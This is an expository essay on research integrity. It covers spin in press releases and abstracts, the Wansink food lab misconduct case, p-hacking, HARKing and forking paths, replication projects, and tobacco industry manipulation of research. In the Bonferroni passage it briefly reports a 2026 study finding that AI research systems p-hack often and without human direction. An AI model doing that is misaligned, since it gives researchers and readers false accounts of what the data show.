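Journalists often learn about a study from a press release, which the university or journal writes to attract coverage. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, compared 70 press releases about randomized trials with the articles they described. They found spin in 28 of the articles' abstract conclusions (40%), in 33 of the press releases (47%) and in 21 of 41 related news items (51%). Press releases were more than five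 times as likely to contain spin if the abstract's conclusion did. No other factor they examined predicted spin in the press releases, which suggests that most of the spin in the news began with the scientists.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the article. About 40% of the press releases exaggerated the advice to readers, 33% exaggerated causal claims, and 36% overstated what an animal study meant for humans.

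| Type of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues used the article as their standard, so they could not detect spin that the article already contained. The two studies are therefore compatible. Authors spin some results in the abstract, and press officers, often with the authors' help, exaggerate others. Neither study was an experiment, and some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But journalists exaggerating independently could hardly have matched the press releases so closely. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing from the exaggeration.

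### Promotional words over time

Researchers also praise their own work more than they used to. *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts between 1974 and 2014* (Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte, 2015) tracked 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust", "innovative" and "unprecedented", in abstracts of biomedical research. The share of abstracts containing these words rose from 2.0% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. The share containing negative words rose much less, from 1.3% to 3.2%. Positive words did not become more common in books over the same period, so a general change in English is unlikely to explain the rise.

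Promotional language has also increased in grant applications. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Successful National Institutes of Health Grant Applications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined about 900,000 abstracts from 1985 to 2020. Nearly all of the 139 promotional adjectives it tracked became more common. Because the sample contained only successful applications, it cannot show whether such words helped applicants win funding.

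Word counts like these are weak evidence of spin because they don't show whether a method was novel. But they suggest that scientists increasingly expect plain descriptions to do worse than promotional ones.

### When spin is fair interpretation

Some of what raters count as spin may be reasonable. The abstract for trial A, for instance, could rightly have stated that the compound might still work. The opposite mistake, treating a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none, is also common. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) criticized it in their study of how abstracts interpret non-significant primary outcomes. If the abstract for trial A had stated that the compound does not lower blood pressure, it would have claimed more than the data support, but Boutron's classification would have recorded no spin because it looks for exaggeration in only one direction.

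Discussing secondary outcomes can also be justified, because patients may care more about one of them than about the primary outcome, which the trial's designers thought most important. Even specialists find it hard to draw the line between spin and legitimate discussion. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, a study of whether GPT models can help find spin in cancer trials, acknowledges that spin is not always easy to tell from a balanced account of the results.

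The objection is strongest against low-level spin, where an abstract may admit that the primary outcome was not significant and then emphasize a more favorable result. In Khan's review, 30 of the 41 abstract conclusions with spin were at this level. Only 11 of the 93 abstracts (12%) had moderate or high spin in their conclusions, so most of the overall rate of 57% depends on milder or more debatable cases. However, leading cardiology journals may have unusually little serious spin. In the earlier studies that Chiu and colleagues pooled, 141 of 474 abstracts (30%) had a high level of spin in their conclusions, which is much harder to defend as interpretation.

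In borderline cases, Chow and colleagues sensibly did not count a discussion of secondary outcomes or subgroups as spin if the authors had clearly reported that the primary outcome was not significant and not tried to overshadow it. The Japanese trial gives this rule some support, since physicians who could see the primary result were not swayed by an overstated conclusion. Raters must still decide what counts as overshadowing, and they will sometimes disagree.

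## The Cornell food lab: hypotheses written after the results

A reader can catch spin by comparing the conclusion with the primary outcome, but only if the authors chose that outcome before they saw the data. If they chose the question afterwards, the hypothesis in the finished article will match the result, and nothing in the text will look wrong. Outsiders rarely find out when this has happened. They found out about Brian Wansink, a marketing professor at Cornell University, because he told them.

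Wansink directed Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, which studied how people's surroundings influence what they eat. The lab became famous for reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers lead children to pick apples. Wansink also helped draw up the 2010 federal dietary guidelines, and his book *Mindless Eating* was a bestseller.

### Four papers from a failed study

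In November 2016 Wansink published a blog post praising a visiting doctoral student. Freethought Blogs' *Science, we have a systemic problem* (2017) reprints much of it. The lab had run a study at an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet, charging some diners half as much as others, and got null results. Wansink later said the original hypothesis was that people who paid more would eat more. He gave the student the data and told her, "There's got to be something here we can salvage". Since Plan A had failed, he proposed Plans B, C and D and described the tables he wanted. Each day she came back with puzzling results, and they thought of new hypotheses and reanalysed the data. Eventually they found some results that held up however they tested them.

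A BuzzFeed News reporter later obtained some of the lab's emails through public records requests. Before the student arrived, Wansink had told her to split the diners into groups, such as men, women, people eating alone and people sitting near the buffet, and then to look for links between those groups and outcomes such as slices of pizza or trips to the buffet. Marginal Revolution's *Mindless Researching* (2018) quotes his encouragement to "squeeze some blood out of this rock".

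The lab published four articles from the data between 2014 and 2016, none of which mentioned Plan A. One reported that diners who paid less enjoyed the food less, and another reported that men ate more when they ate with women.

### What outsiders could check

The articles also did not disclose that they shared a dataset. Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown, who had read the blog post, inferred it from details that recurred across the articles, including the restaurant and the flyers offering the buffet for $4 or $8. When they asked for the data, the lab's communications specialist suggested that they run the study again. They instead compared the published numbers with one another, and *Statistical heartburn* (2017) lists about 150 inconsistencies.

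Some of these inconsistencies could be found without software. The average of ten whole-number answers is a whole number divided by ten, so it can have only one decimal place, but one table gave averages of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten. Two articles reported 122 diners, another reported 105 and the last reported 95. The last was about guilt and overeating, yet it seems to have left out everyone who ate more than three slices.

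The lab then released the data. In *Statistical infarction*, Anaya et al. (2017) found no evidence of fabrication in the data but many missing, unusual or logically impossible responses. By then they had found problems in at least 45 of the lab's publications.

Cornell's first internal review, in April 2017, concluded that Wansink had made many mistakes but had not committed misconduct, according to Retraction Watch's *The correct values are impossible to establish*. The university reopened the case that November and in September 2018 found that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data, using problematic statistical techniques and failing to preserve results. He resigned, effective June 2019. BuzzFeed News' *Cornell Just Found Brian Wansink Guilty Of Scientific Misconduct* covers the announcement and his reply that there had been no fraud or intentional misreporting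 and that, with one debatable exception, his errors had not changed any study's conclusions. The day before the announcement, the *JAMA* journals had retracted six of his papers because nobody could produce the original data.

Two months later, Cornell's provost wrote that a faculty committee had found that Wansink falsified data (Dahlberg, 2018, *Cornell finds laboratory head falsified data*). This need not contradict the critics' view that nobody had invented the pizza data, because falsification includes misreporting real data and the committee's findings covered more than the buffet study. The university withheld its full report to protect the people it had interviewed. It promised a summary of a second investigation, but Brown (2023, *A coda to the Wansink story*) learned that the investigation had covered only papers linked to federal funding and that Cornell would not release the summary.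 According to Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*), 18 of his papers have since been retracted.

Most of the documented offences concern wrong numbers, missing records and authorship, but the method in the blog post would have been unsound even if every figure had been right.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a researcher tests an effect that does not exist. At the 5% level, the test has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. If the researcher runs k independent tests of this sort, the chance that all of them come out non-significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

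1 − 0.95^k

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is 23% for 5 independent tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. In his email, Wansink named 11 groups of diners and 5 outcomes, which makes 55 combinations. Suppose price had no effect on anything, and the student compared the half-price and full-price diners in each combination. If the 55 tests were independent, at least one would be significant 94% of the time. The true chance is lower because the groups overlap and people who make more trips to the buffet also eat more slices, but the average number of false positives is still 55 × 0.05, or nearly three. Nobody outside the lab knows how many tests the student ran.

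Robustness checks on the surviving results do not solve the problem. If the half-price diners who sat near the buffet happened to be unusually hungry that fortnight, they will look hungry in every reanalysis of the same questionnaires. Wansink told reporters that an independent group had confirmed the basic findings of the pizza papers. If that group reran the analyses on the lab's own data, it could confirm the calculations but not rule out that the patterns arose by chance.

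The simplest remedy for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result must reach 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. The correction works only if the researcher counts and reports every test, and p-hackers don't. The search also used to take time, months in the student's case, whereas Thomas and colleagues note that AI research systems now p-hack often and without human direction.

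A researcher can get a false positive with fewer than 20 tests. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 people in each group. They allowed for some ordinary choices a researcher might make and counted how often at least one option gave a significant result.

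| Choices open to the researcher | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, any of which the researcher may drop | 12.6% |
| The first two choices combined | 14.4% |
| The first three combined | 30.9% |
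| All four combined | 60.7% |

Together, the four choices raise the chance of a false positive about as much as running 18 independent tests, although a reviewer would probably accept each one. Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment with students and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made them almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). They had adjusted for the age of each student's father, left out a third group that heard a different song, and checked the results after every ten or so students. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33. Simmons and colleagues attributed such results in the literature to the ambiguity of the choices combined with the researcher's wish for a significant finding, not to malice.

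### P-hacking, HARKing and forking paths

The buffet papers involved both p-hacking and HARKing, but either can occur alone. A researcher can p-hack while testing a genuine hypothesis, by running many analyses and reporting a favourable one. The lab's study of apples and cartoon stickers set out to test whether stickers would make children choose fruit. In January 2012 Wansink complained to his co-authors that its p-value was 0.06 and wrote that it would be good to get the value below 0.05. The article appeared that year, still reporting 0.06. If they had instead tried one analysis after another until the value fell, they would have p-hacked without changing their hypothesis.

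HARKing misreports when the hypothesis arose. If a researcher runs a single planned test, gets a significant result in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and rewrites the introduction to predict it, that is HARKing without p-hacking. The p-value is correct for a two-sided test, but readers will wrongly believe that a theory passed a test it could have failed.

Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths can arise even when researchers don't search their data for a result or give a false account of what they did. Their examples include work by another Cornell professor, the psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In one of them, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, before the computer had chosen the position. They guessed correctly 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures and 49.8%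 for the others. Bem presented the result for erotic pictures as evidence of precognition. His hypothesis came first and he may have run just one test per experiment, but he could also have presented a high score on all the pictures, or only on the non-erotic ones, as evidence.

Each problem leaves different evidence. A complete record of the computer's output would reveal p-hacking, and a dated research plan would reveal HARKing. With forking paths, the output might contain a single test that fits a vague plan. An outsider would then have to ask what the researcher would have done if the data had come out differently, and the researcher may not know.

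### Why a tidy story pays

The term HARKing comes from the social psychologist Norbert Kerr, who asked in his 1998 article *HARKing* why scientists do it when most were taught to state a hypothesis and then test it. He put much of the blame on editors and reviewers, who reward confirmed hypotheses and like an article to tell a good story, in which the theory leads to a prediction and the data support it. A failed hypothesis interrupts the story, and an unexplained surprise makes the theory look weak. Hindsight also contributes, since a result that nobody expected can soon feel like something the researchers knew all along.

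Kerr also found the practice in advice to students. In a widely read guide to writing articles, Bem told authors to write the article that makes the most sense given the results, not the one they had planned. He reasoned that readers want to know what the data show, and that a history of wrong guesses would waste their time. But, as Kerr objected, wrong guesses are also information. If articles leave them out, other researchers may try the same idea again, and a chance finding can enter the literature as a theory that has already passed a test.

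The Cornell emails show this pressure unusually plainly. Wansink wrote that he wanted one study to "go virally big time" and described mining another for "significance and a good story". When a journal rejected a paper, the lab often tried less selective ones until one accepted it. Peer review did not stop flawed papers. One reviewer praised a 2012 study of vegetables with catchy names as well written, and could hardly have seen its error, which was that some of the children were preschoolers, not the 8- to 11-year-olds described. Junior researchers felt the pressure too. A visiting student from Finland told BuzzFeed News that she felt like a failure when she could not find support for the conclusions Wansink wanted, and only later realized that there was nothing in the data to find.

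### How common it is

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to measure such practices in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They wrote to almost 6,000 psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 answered, saying which of ten practices they had ever engaged in. To encourage honesty, the researchers told some of them that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were. Answers scored higher if they proved more common than respondents as a whole had predicted.

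| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcomes | 63% | 67% |
| Collecting more data after checking for significance | 56% | 58% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 46% | 50% |
| Excluding data after seeing the effect of doing so | 38% | 43% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27% | 35% |
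| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The psychologists Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz disputed these figures in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016). The survey counted anyone who had left out an outcome even once in a twenty-year career as admitting to the practice, so its figures do not measure how often people do these things. Several questions also covered innocent conduct, such as leaving out an outcome because the equipment broke. Fiedler and Schwarz reworded the questions, asked more than a thousand German psychologists how often they had done each thing, and got much lower rates. Their criticism is right about frequency, so the table does not show that a third of psychology papers contain HARKing. It weakens the narrower finding less, that many psychologists have done these things at some point and will admit it.

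Chan and colleagues used protocols to find omissions that trialists denied, which showed that documents are better evidence than memory. Ernest O'Boyle, George Banks and Erik Gonzalez-Mulé found a comparable source for management research. Doctoral students usually state their hypotheses in a dissertation, which remains on record, and then turn it into a journal article. *The Chrysalis Effect* (first published in 2014) compared 142 dissertations with the articles that came from them. The ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses was 0.82 to 1 in the dissertations (about 45% supported) and 1.94 to 1 in the articles (about 66%).

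The authors had dropped failed hypotheses and added new, successful ones. Some had reversed the direction of a prediction, and some had altered the data. Part of this is reasonable, since a journal article is much shorter than a dissertation and reviewers may ask authors to cut or add hypotheses. However, lack of space should remove successful and failed hypotheses at similar rates, and it cannot explain a reversed prediction. The dissertations may have contained hypotheses written after the results, which comparing them with the articles would miss.

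### When post hoc hypotheses are acceptable

Several scientists who commented on the Freethought Blogs post defended the reuse of old data. Astronomers, for instance, search archived telescope images for objects that nobody was looking for when the images were taken. One commenter described a study of about 12,000 people that gave the opposite of the expected result. The team explored the data for an explanation, published what it found, and labelled that part exploratory. Management researchers John Hollenbeck and Patrick Wright have proposed calling this practice "Tharking", short for transparent HARKing, and Kerr did not object to hypotheses that authors openly present as post hoc.

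The psychologist Mark Rubin goes further and defends some undisclosed cases. In *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (2017), he separates three forms of HARKing. Researchers may build a hypothesis from their own results, search the literature afterwards for an existing hypothesis that fits them, or leave out a hypothesis that failed. He thinks the literature search often does little harm. If a theory published in 1990 implies that men eat more in front of women, it does so whether the researchers read it before or after collecting the buffet data. Readers can judge whether the hypothesis follows from the theory. In his later paper *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin argues that Kerr's list of harms is largely mistaken or unproven, and that it is premature to blame HARKing for low replication rates.

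The usual reply draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a claim would probably have failed if it were false. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has used this idea to explain the value of preregistration, which lets readers judge how easily a prediction could have failed. Authors who search the literature after seeing the data can choose whichever theory fits. One will usually be available, since psychology has theories to explain why people would enjoy a cheap meal more and why they would enjoy it less. The theory may be old and the prediction may follow from it, but the authors would never have reported a failure. Rubin is right that the date of an idea does not change its logical relation to the data. But readers need to know how many ideas the authors tried, and an article that presents the one that fit as the original prediction conceals that number.

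The buffet study also gives little support for leaving out failed hypotheses. Plan A seems to have come from an earlier experiment by the same lab at a different pizza buffet, where diners who paid more ate more. When Plan A failed, the lab had probably failed to replicate its own published finding, and it didn't report this in any of the four papers.

Disclosure would not have fully rescued the pizza research. In March 2018, in *I fear that many people are drawing the wrong lessons*, Gelman objected to treating the affair as a story about p-hacking. He argued that weak theory and very noisy data were more serious problems, and that preregistration cannot fix them. Suppose the lab had preregistered the best pattern from its first study and tested it on another 122 diners at the restaurant. If price changed their enjoyment by 0.2 standard deviations, Cohen's landmark for a small effect, the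 new study would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

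## Replication projects and inflated effects

A study with as little statistical power as a rerun of the buffet experiment also misleads readers when it finds an effect, because its statistically significant estimates are nearly always too large.

### Why significant results overstate effects

Suppose a treatment's true effect is to raise a score by 0.2 standard deviations, and a researcher compares two groups of 50 people. The standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2 standard deviations, so the estimated effect must reach 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39, to be significant. An accurate estimate of 0.2 would therefore not be significant (p = 0.32).

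If 1,000 teams ran this study, about 170 would get a significant result, one or two of them in the wrong direction. The significant estimates in the right direction would average about 0.5, two and a half times the true effect of 0.2. If journals published only those, readers would see a consistent literature on a medium-sized effect. This selection would inflate the effect even if no team p-hacked. The inflation is much smaller in larger studies. With 400 people per group, power is 81% and the significant estimates average 0.22.

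As with the antidepressant trials, a second team that relied on the published effect size would recruit too few people. Here, a replication planned for 90% power would actually have about 25%.

### How many findings are false

Selection for significance also lets through effects that do not exist. John Ioannidis estimated how many in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). In his calculation, the share of significant findings that are true depends on the power of the studies and on R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses that researchers test:

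share true = (power × R) / (power × R + 0.05)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so that R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 1/9. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, they will get 80 true positives and 45 false positives, so 64% of their significant findings will be true. With 20% power the share falls to 31%. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the proportion of would-be null results that researchers report as significant because of p-hacking or selective reporting. If that proportion is 30%, only 22% of significant findings are true even at 80% power.

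Ioannidis's estimate depends mostly on the bias term, whose values he assumed rather than measured. The statisticians Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland raised this objection in 2007, and also pointed out that the calculation gives a p-value of 0.001 no more weight than one of 0.05. In 2014 Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used p-values from leading medical journals to estimate that about 14% of the findings were false. *Czy naukowcy się mylą?*, a Polish article on the replication crisis published by OKO.press, contrasts this figure with Ioannidis's estimate of more than half. But Jager and Leek's method assumes that the p-values of false findings are spread evenly below 0.05, which is wrong if authors report the smallest of several p-values. Ioannidis's formula is correct, but it cannot settle how much of the literature is false without good values for R and bias.

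### Repeating the studies

Turner's team could measure inflation in antidepressant trials because the FDA held every result. Most fields have no such archive, so researchers have to repeat published studies and compare the results. The drug companies Amgen and Bayer reported success rates of 11% and 25% in early attempts, but released very little information about the studies that failed.

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered the plans before collecting data.

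Later projects followed similar rules. The economist Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). Each replication had at least 90% power to detect the original effect. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals.

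Laboratory biology experiments proved harder to repeat. A project on early-stage cancer research planned to redo 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly accessible for only four of the 193, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021). *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of the 50 completed experiments.

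The largest and most varied project was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not analysed.

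| Field and year of report | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Replication effect as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 studies with positive results | 36% | 49% |
| Economics experiments, 2016 | 18 studies | 61% | 66% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 studies | 62% | 50% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects with numerical data | 43% | 15% |
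| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE), 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | 42% |

(The 2018 figures come from a summary on the website Calibration Ledger. The last column mixes averages and medians, and the projects measured effects on different scales, so small differences between rows mean little.)

Replication rates varied considerably, but the effects shrank in every project. In SCORE, 80% of the papers had a smaller effect in the replication. Psychology's 36% partly reflects the mix of topics, since half of the cognitive studies replicated but only a quarter of the social ones did. SCORE found no significant difference between its six disciplines, whose rates ran from 43% in economics to 63% in education, although education had only 13 papers. About 10% of the SCORE papers produced a significant result in the opposite direction, which is more than chance would explain.

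False positives explain only part of the inflation. Camerer and colleagues estimated that even the true findings in their sample had effects 71% as large as those published. The cancer results also fit selection for significance. On a combined measure of success, 39 of 97 positive effects replicated (40%), compared with 12 of 15 null effects (80%), though 15 is a small sample.

### What counts as a successful replication

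The rates in the table use the commonest definition of success, a significant result in the original direction. Others give quite different answers.

| Definition of success | Psychology, 2015 | Cancer biology, 2021 | SCORE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 18% | 29% |
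| Researchers judge that it replicated | 39% | not used | 51% |
| Significant when the original and replication are pooled | 68% | 62% | 75% |

The first definition counts a replication with a p-value of 0.06 as a failure. In *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (Retraction Watch, 2016), Camerer said that only four of the seven economics failures were clear. The other three had large effects that fell short of significance. On four other indicators, the economics replication rate was between 67% and 78%.

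The confidence-interval definition tests whether the published effect was the right size. It is strict when the replication is large, because the interval is narrow and even slight inflation puts the original effect outside it. When the replication is small, the definition can be far too lenient, since a result near zero counts as a success if its interval is wide enough to include the original effect.

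Pooling gives the highest rates because it treats the original estimate as unbiased. As the first example showed, an estimate published because it was significant is usually too large. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, calculated the size of this bias for studies like those in SCORE. When the true effect is zero, pooling an original study of 218 participants with a replication of 556 still gives an average correlation of about 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They also found that one original and one replication often contain too little information to decide whether a finding replicated, whichever definition is used.

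Two other kinds of check reuse the original data. In a SCORE study described in UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, independent analysts reanalysed data from 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of 504 reanalyses, but all the analysts agreed with it for only 34% of the papers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on a project in which teams tried to reproduce the published numbers in 64 recent articles. The teams fully succeeded 58% of the time when they started from the authors' final dataset, and 28% when they started from the raw data. Much of what determines a result apparently happens while researchers clean the data, before the analysis the article describes.

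### The dispute over the 2015 project

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, the political scientist Gary King and two colleagues criticized the psychology project in *Science* in 2016, arguing that its data were consistent with a very high replication rate.

Gilbert's team argued that some replications differed too much from the originals. One tested Italians instead of Americans on attitudes towards African Americans. By the confidence-interval definition, about 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan, compared with 15% of the others. Gilbert's team also thought that a single replication was too weak a test. They pointed to Many Labs, an earlier project that repeated each of its studies in about 35 laboratories and replicated 85% of them by pooling the data. They calculated that its rate would have been about a third with only one laboratory per study.

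The psychology project's team replied that the link with endorsement was only a correlation. Authors who doubt a finding may be less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. The team concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and that neither was yet warranted.

"Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science" allowed for some replications failing by chance. If every original effect had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 of the 97 replications should have been significant, but only 35 were. If the original studies had not been selected for their results, chance would also have made the replication effect larger about as often as smaller, but the original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs.

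A later project, Many Labs 5, tested the complaint about fidelity. It reran ten of the psychology replications whose designs the original authors had criticized, using both the old designs and versions revised after peer review, in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor fidelity therefore explains very little of the shrinkage in those ten cases.

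The complaint about power has held up better. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, but the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and only 0.10 in the replications. A replication with 556 participants, the median for SCORE's claims, would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably tested real effects that are much smaller than the published ones. Van Aert and colleagues combined each original with its replication using several methods, some of which correct for selection. They could rule out an effect of zero in 59% to 81% of pairs, depending on the method. The corrected estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's.

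Whether this is a crisis depends on what replication rate one should expect. In a survey cited in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, 52% of scientists thought there was a significant crisis, but the blog post *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a rate low without setting a target. Tyner and colleagues agree that the best rate is unknown, and that risky research on unlikely ideas will produce many false leads. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, add that the cancer project could not show how often laboratory research wrongly discards treatments that would have worked.

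These are good reasons not to treat a 49% replication rate as proof that half the literature is worthless, but they do not excuse inflated effects. A researcher can test an unlikely idea and still report the size of the effect correctly, and doctors or officials who rely on an inflated figure will expect too much even if the effect is real.

### Can readers tell which findings are weak?

Researchers are fairly good at guessing which studies will replicate. In a prediction market, they trade shares that pay out if a study replicates, so the share price is roughly the traders' estimate of the probability that it will. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran markets on 41 of the psychology studies before the results were known. The final prices correctly predicted the outcome for 71% of the studies, compared with 58% for a survey of the same researchers beforehand. When Michael Gordon and colleagues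 pooled four such projects in 2021, the markets were right for 73% of the 103 findings.

Published studies often contain clues to whether they will replicate. In the economics project, the original studies' sample sizes and p-values were good predictors of success, according to Caltech's *Experimental Economics*. The Open Science Collaboration found that studies with higher p-values and more surprising results replicated less often, while the experience of the original team made almost no difference. In a 2020 study by Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, people with no training in social science predicted replication better than chance. They were right 59% of the time after reading a short description of each study, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

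Cancer researchers made much worse forecasts. On average they gave the first replications in the cancer project a 75% chance of reaching significance, but none of the five with results at the time did. Researchers with more expertise on the specific topic forecast less accurately. With only five studies, this may be bad luck, but specialists may also trust their own field too much.

In psychology and economics, at least, some of the knowledge needed to doubt weak findings existed when journals accepted them. The traders had to judge only whether a result would hold up, and they earned money for being right. Peer reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, and they gain little from correctly doubting a result that later fails.

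## Tobacco and drug companies as research sponsors

A sponsor, unlike a peer reviewer, can lose a lot of money if a result is unwelcome. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama linked passive smoking to lung cancer, which gave governments a reason to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aircraft. Tobacco companies could expect such bans to reduce cigarette sales.

### Reviews of passive smoking

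Over the next fifteen years, reviews of the evidence disagreed about whether passive smoking was harmful. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 to find out why. Two trained assessors scored each review's quality without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing. The assessors and one of the two researchers also classified each review's conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted reviewers as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the reviewers had received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

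Of the 106 reviews that Barnes and Bero examined, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those. When Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Together with the counts, that ratio implies that affiliated authors wrote only about two of the other 67 reviews, so roughly 94% of their reviews found passive smoking not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest.

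The interval is wide because so few affiliated authors dissented, but even its lower end indicates a very strong association. The evidence that quality made no difference is much weaker. The odds ratio for quality was 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, which is too wide to show whether quality mattered.

The association also does not show whether the companies paid reviewers to reach a conclusion or found reviewers who already believed it and paid them to write. Published articles cannot settle this, but the companies' own files provide some evidence.

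### What the companies' files revealed

In 1998 the largest US tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states and had to release millions of internal documents. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses them to describe how the industry ran its research. In 1978 a polling firm advised the industry's trade association that the best answer to public concern was credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Ten years later, Philip Morris proposed teams of scientists in every major region, organized partly by American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive".

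Tobacco companies founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, saying publicly that it would fund independent science. It had a board of respected researchers to review proposals, but from 1966 industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million for "special projects". Law firms also paid directly for research into other possible causes of disease, such as genes, stress and low-protein diets. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson gave another reason for the special projects: to find scientists who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators.

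The companies sometimes chose the authors too. Their main objection to Hirayama's work was that some women who called themselves non-smokers really smoked, and that these women were more likely to have husbands who smoked. They wanted a study to support this objection. Japanese researchers carried out the Japanese Spousal Smoking Study, but a tobacco industry law firm managed it and a tobacco company scientist supervised it. The 1995 article listed one author, the industry consultant Peter Lee. It acknowledged tobacco company funding but did not mention the lawyers or the scientist. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese researchers, did not know that Lee had published the study. He had kept the original data, and he later reported that Lee had left out results that did not support the objection and that the full data changed the conclusion.

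The clearest evidence that a sponsor changed a reviewer's conclusion comes from two drafts of a review of sudden infant death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compared them with the published article. Philip Morris had commissioned the review in 1997 from a consultant, Frank Sullivan. His first draft concluded that exposure to smoke before birth and exposure after birth were independent risk factors. After company executives sent him comments and met with him, he wrote that the effects of exposure after birth were "less well established". In support, he cited a 1999 study with too little statistical power to find an effect and an earlier review that Philip Morris had also paid for. By 2004 Sullivan's review had been cited at least 19 times, but no other article had cited the earlier one. His article disclosed the funding but not the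 executives' role in the review.

Companies also withheld unwelcome results and hid their role in published reports. A German laboratory that Philip Morris had bought in 1970 found that the smoke drifting from the end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but did not publish the finding. In the 1980s, British American Tobacco secretly wrote two reports on advertising bans for the International Advertising Association. According to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, the reports listed a marketing professor as editor and did not disclose any tobacco funding.

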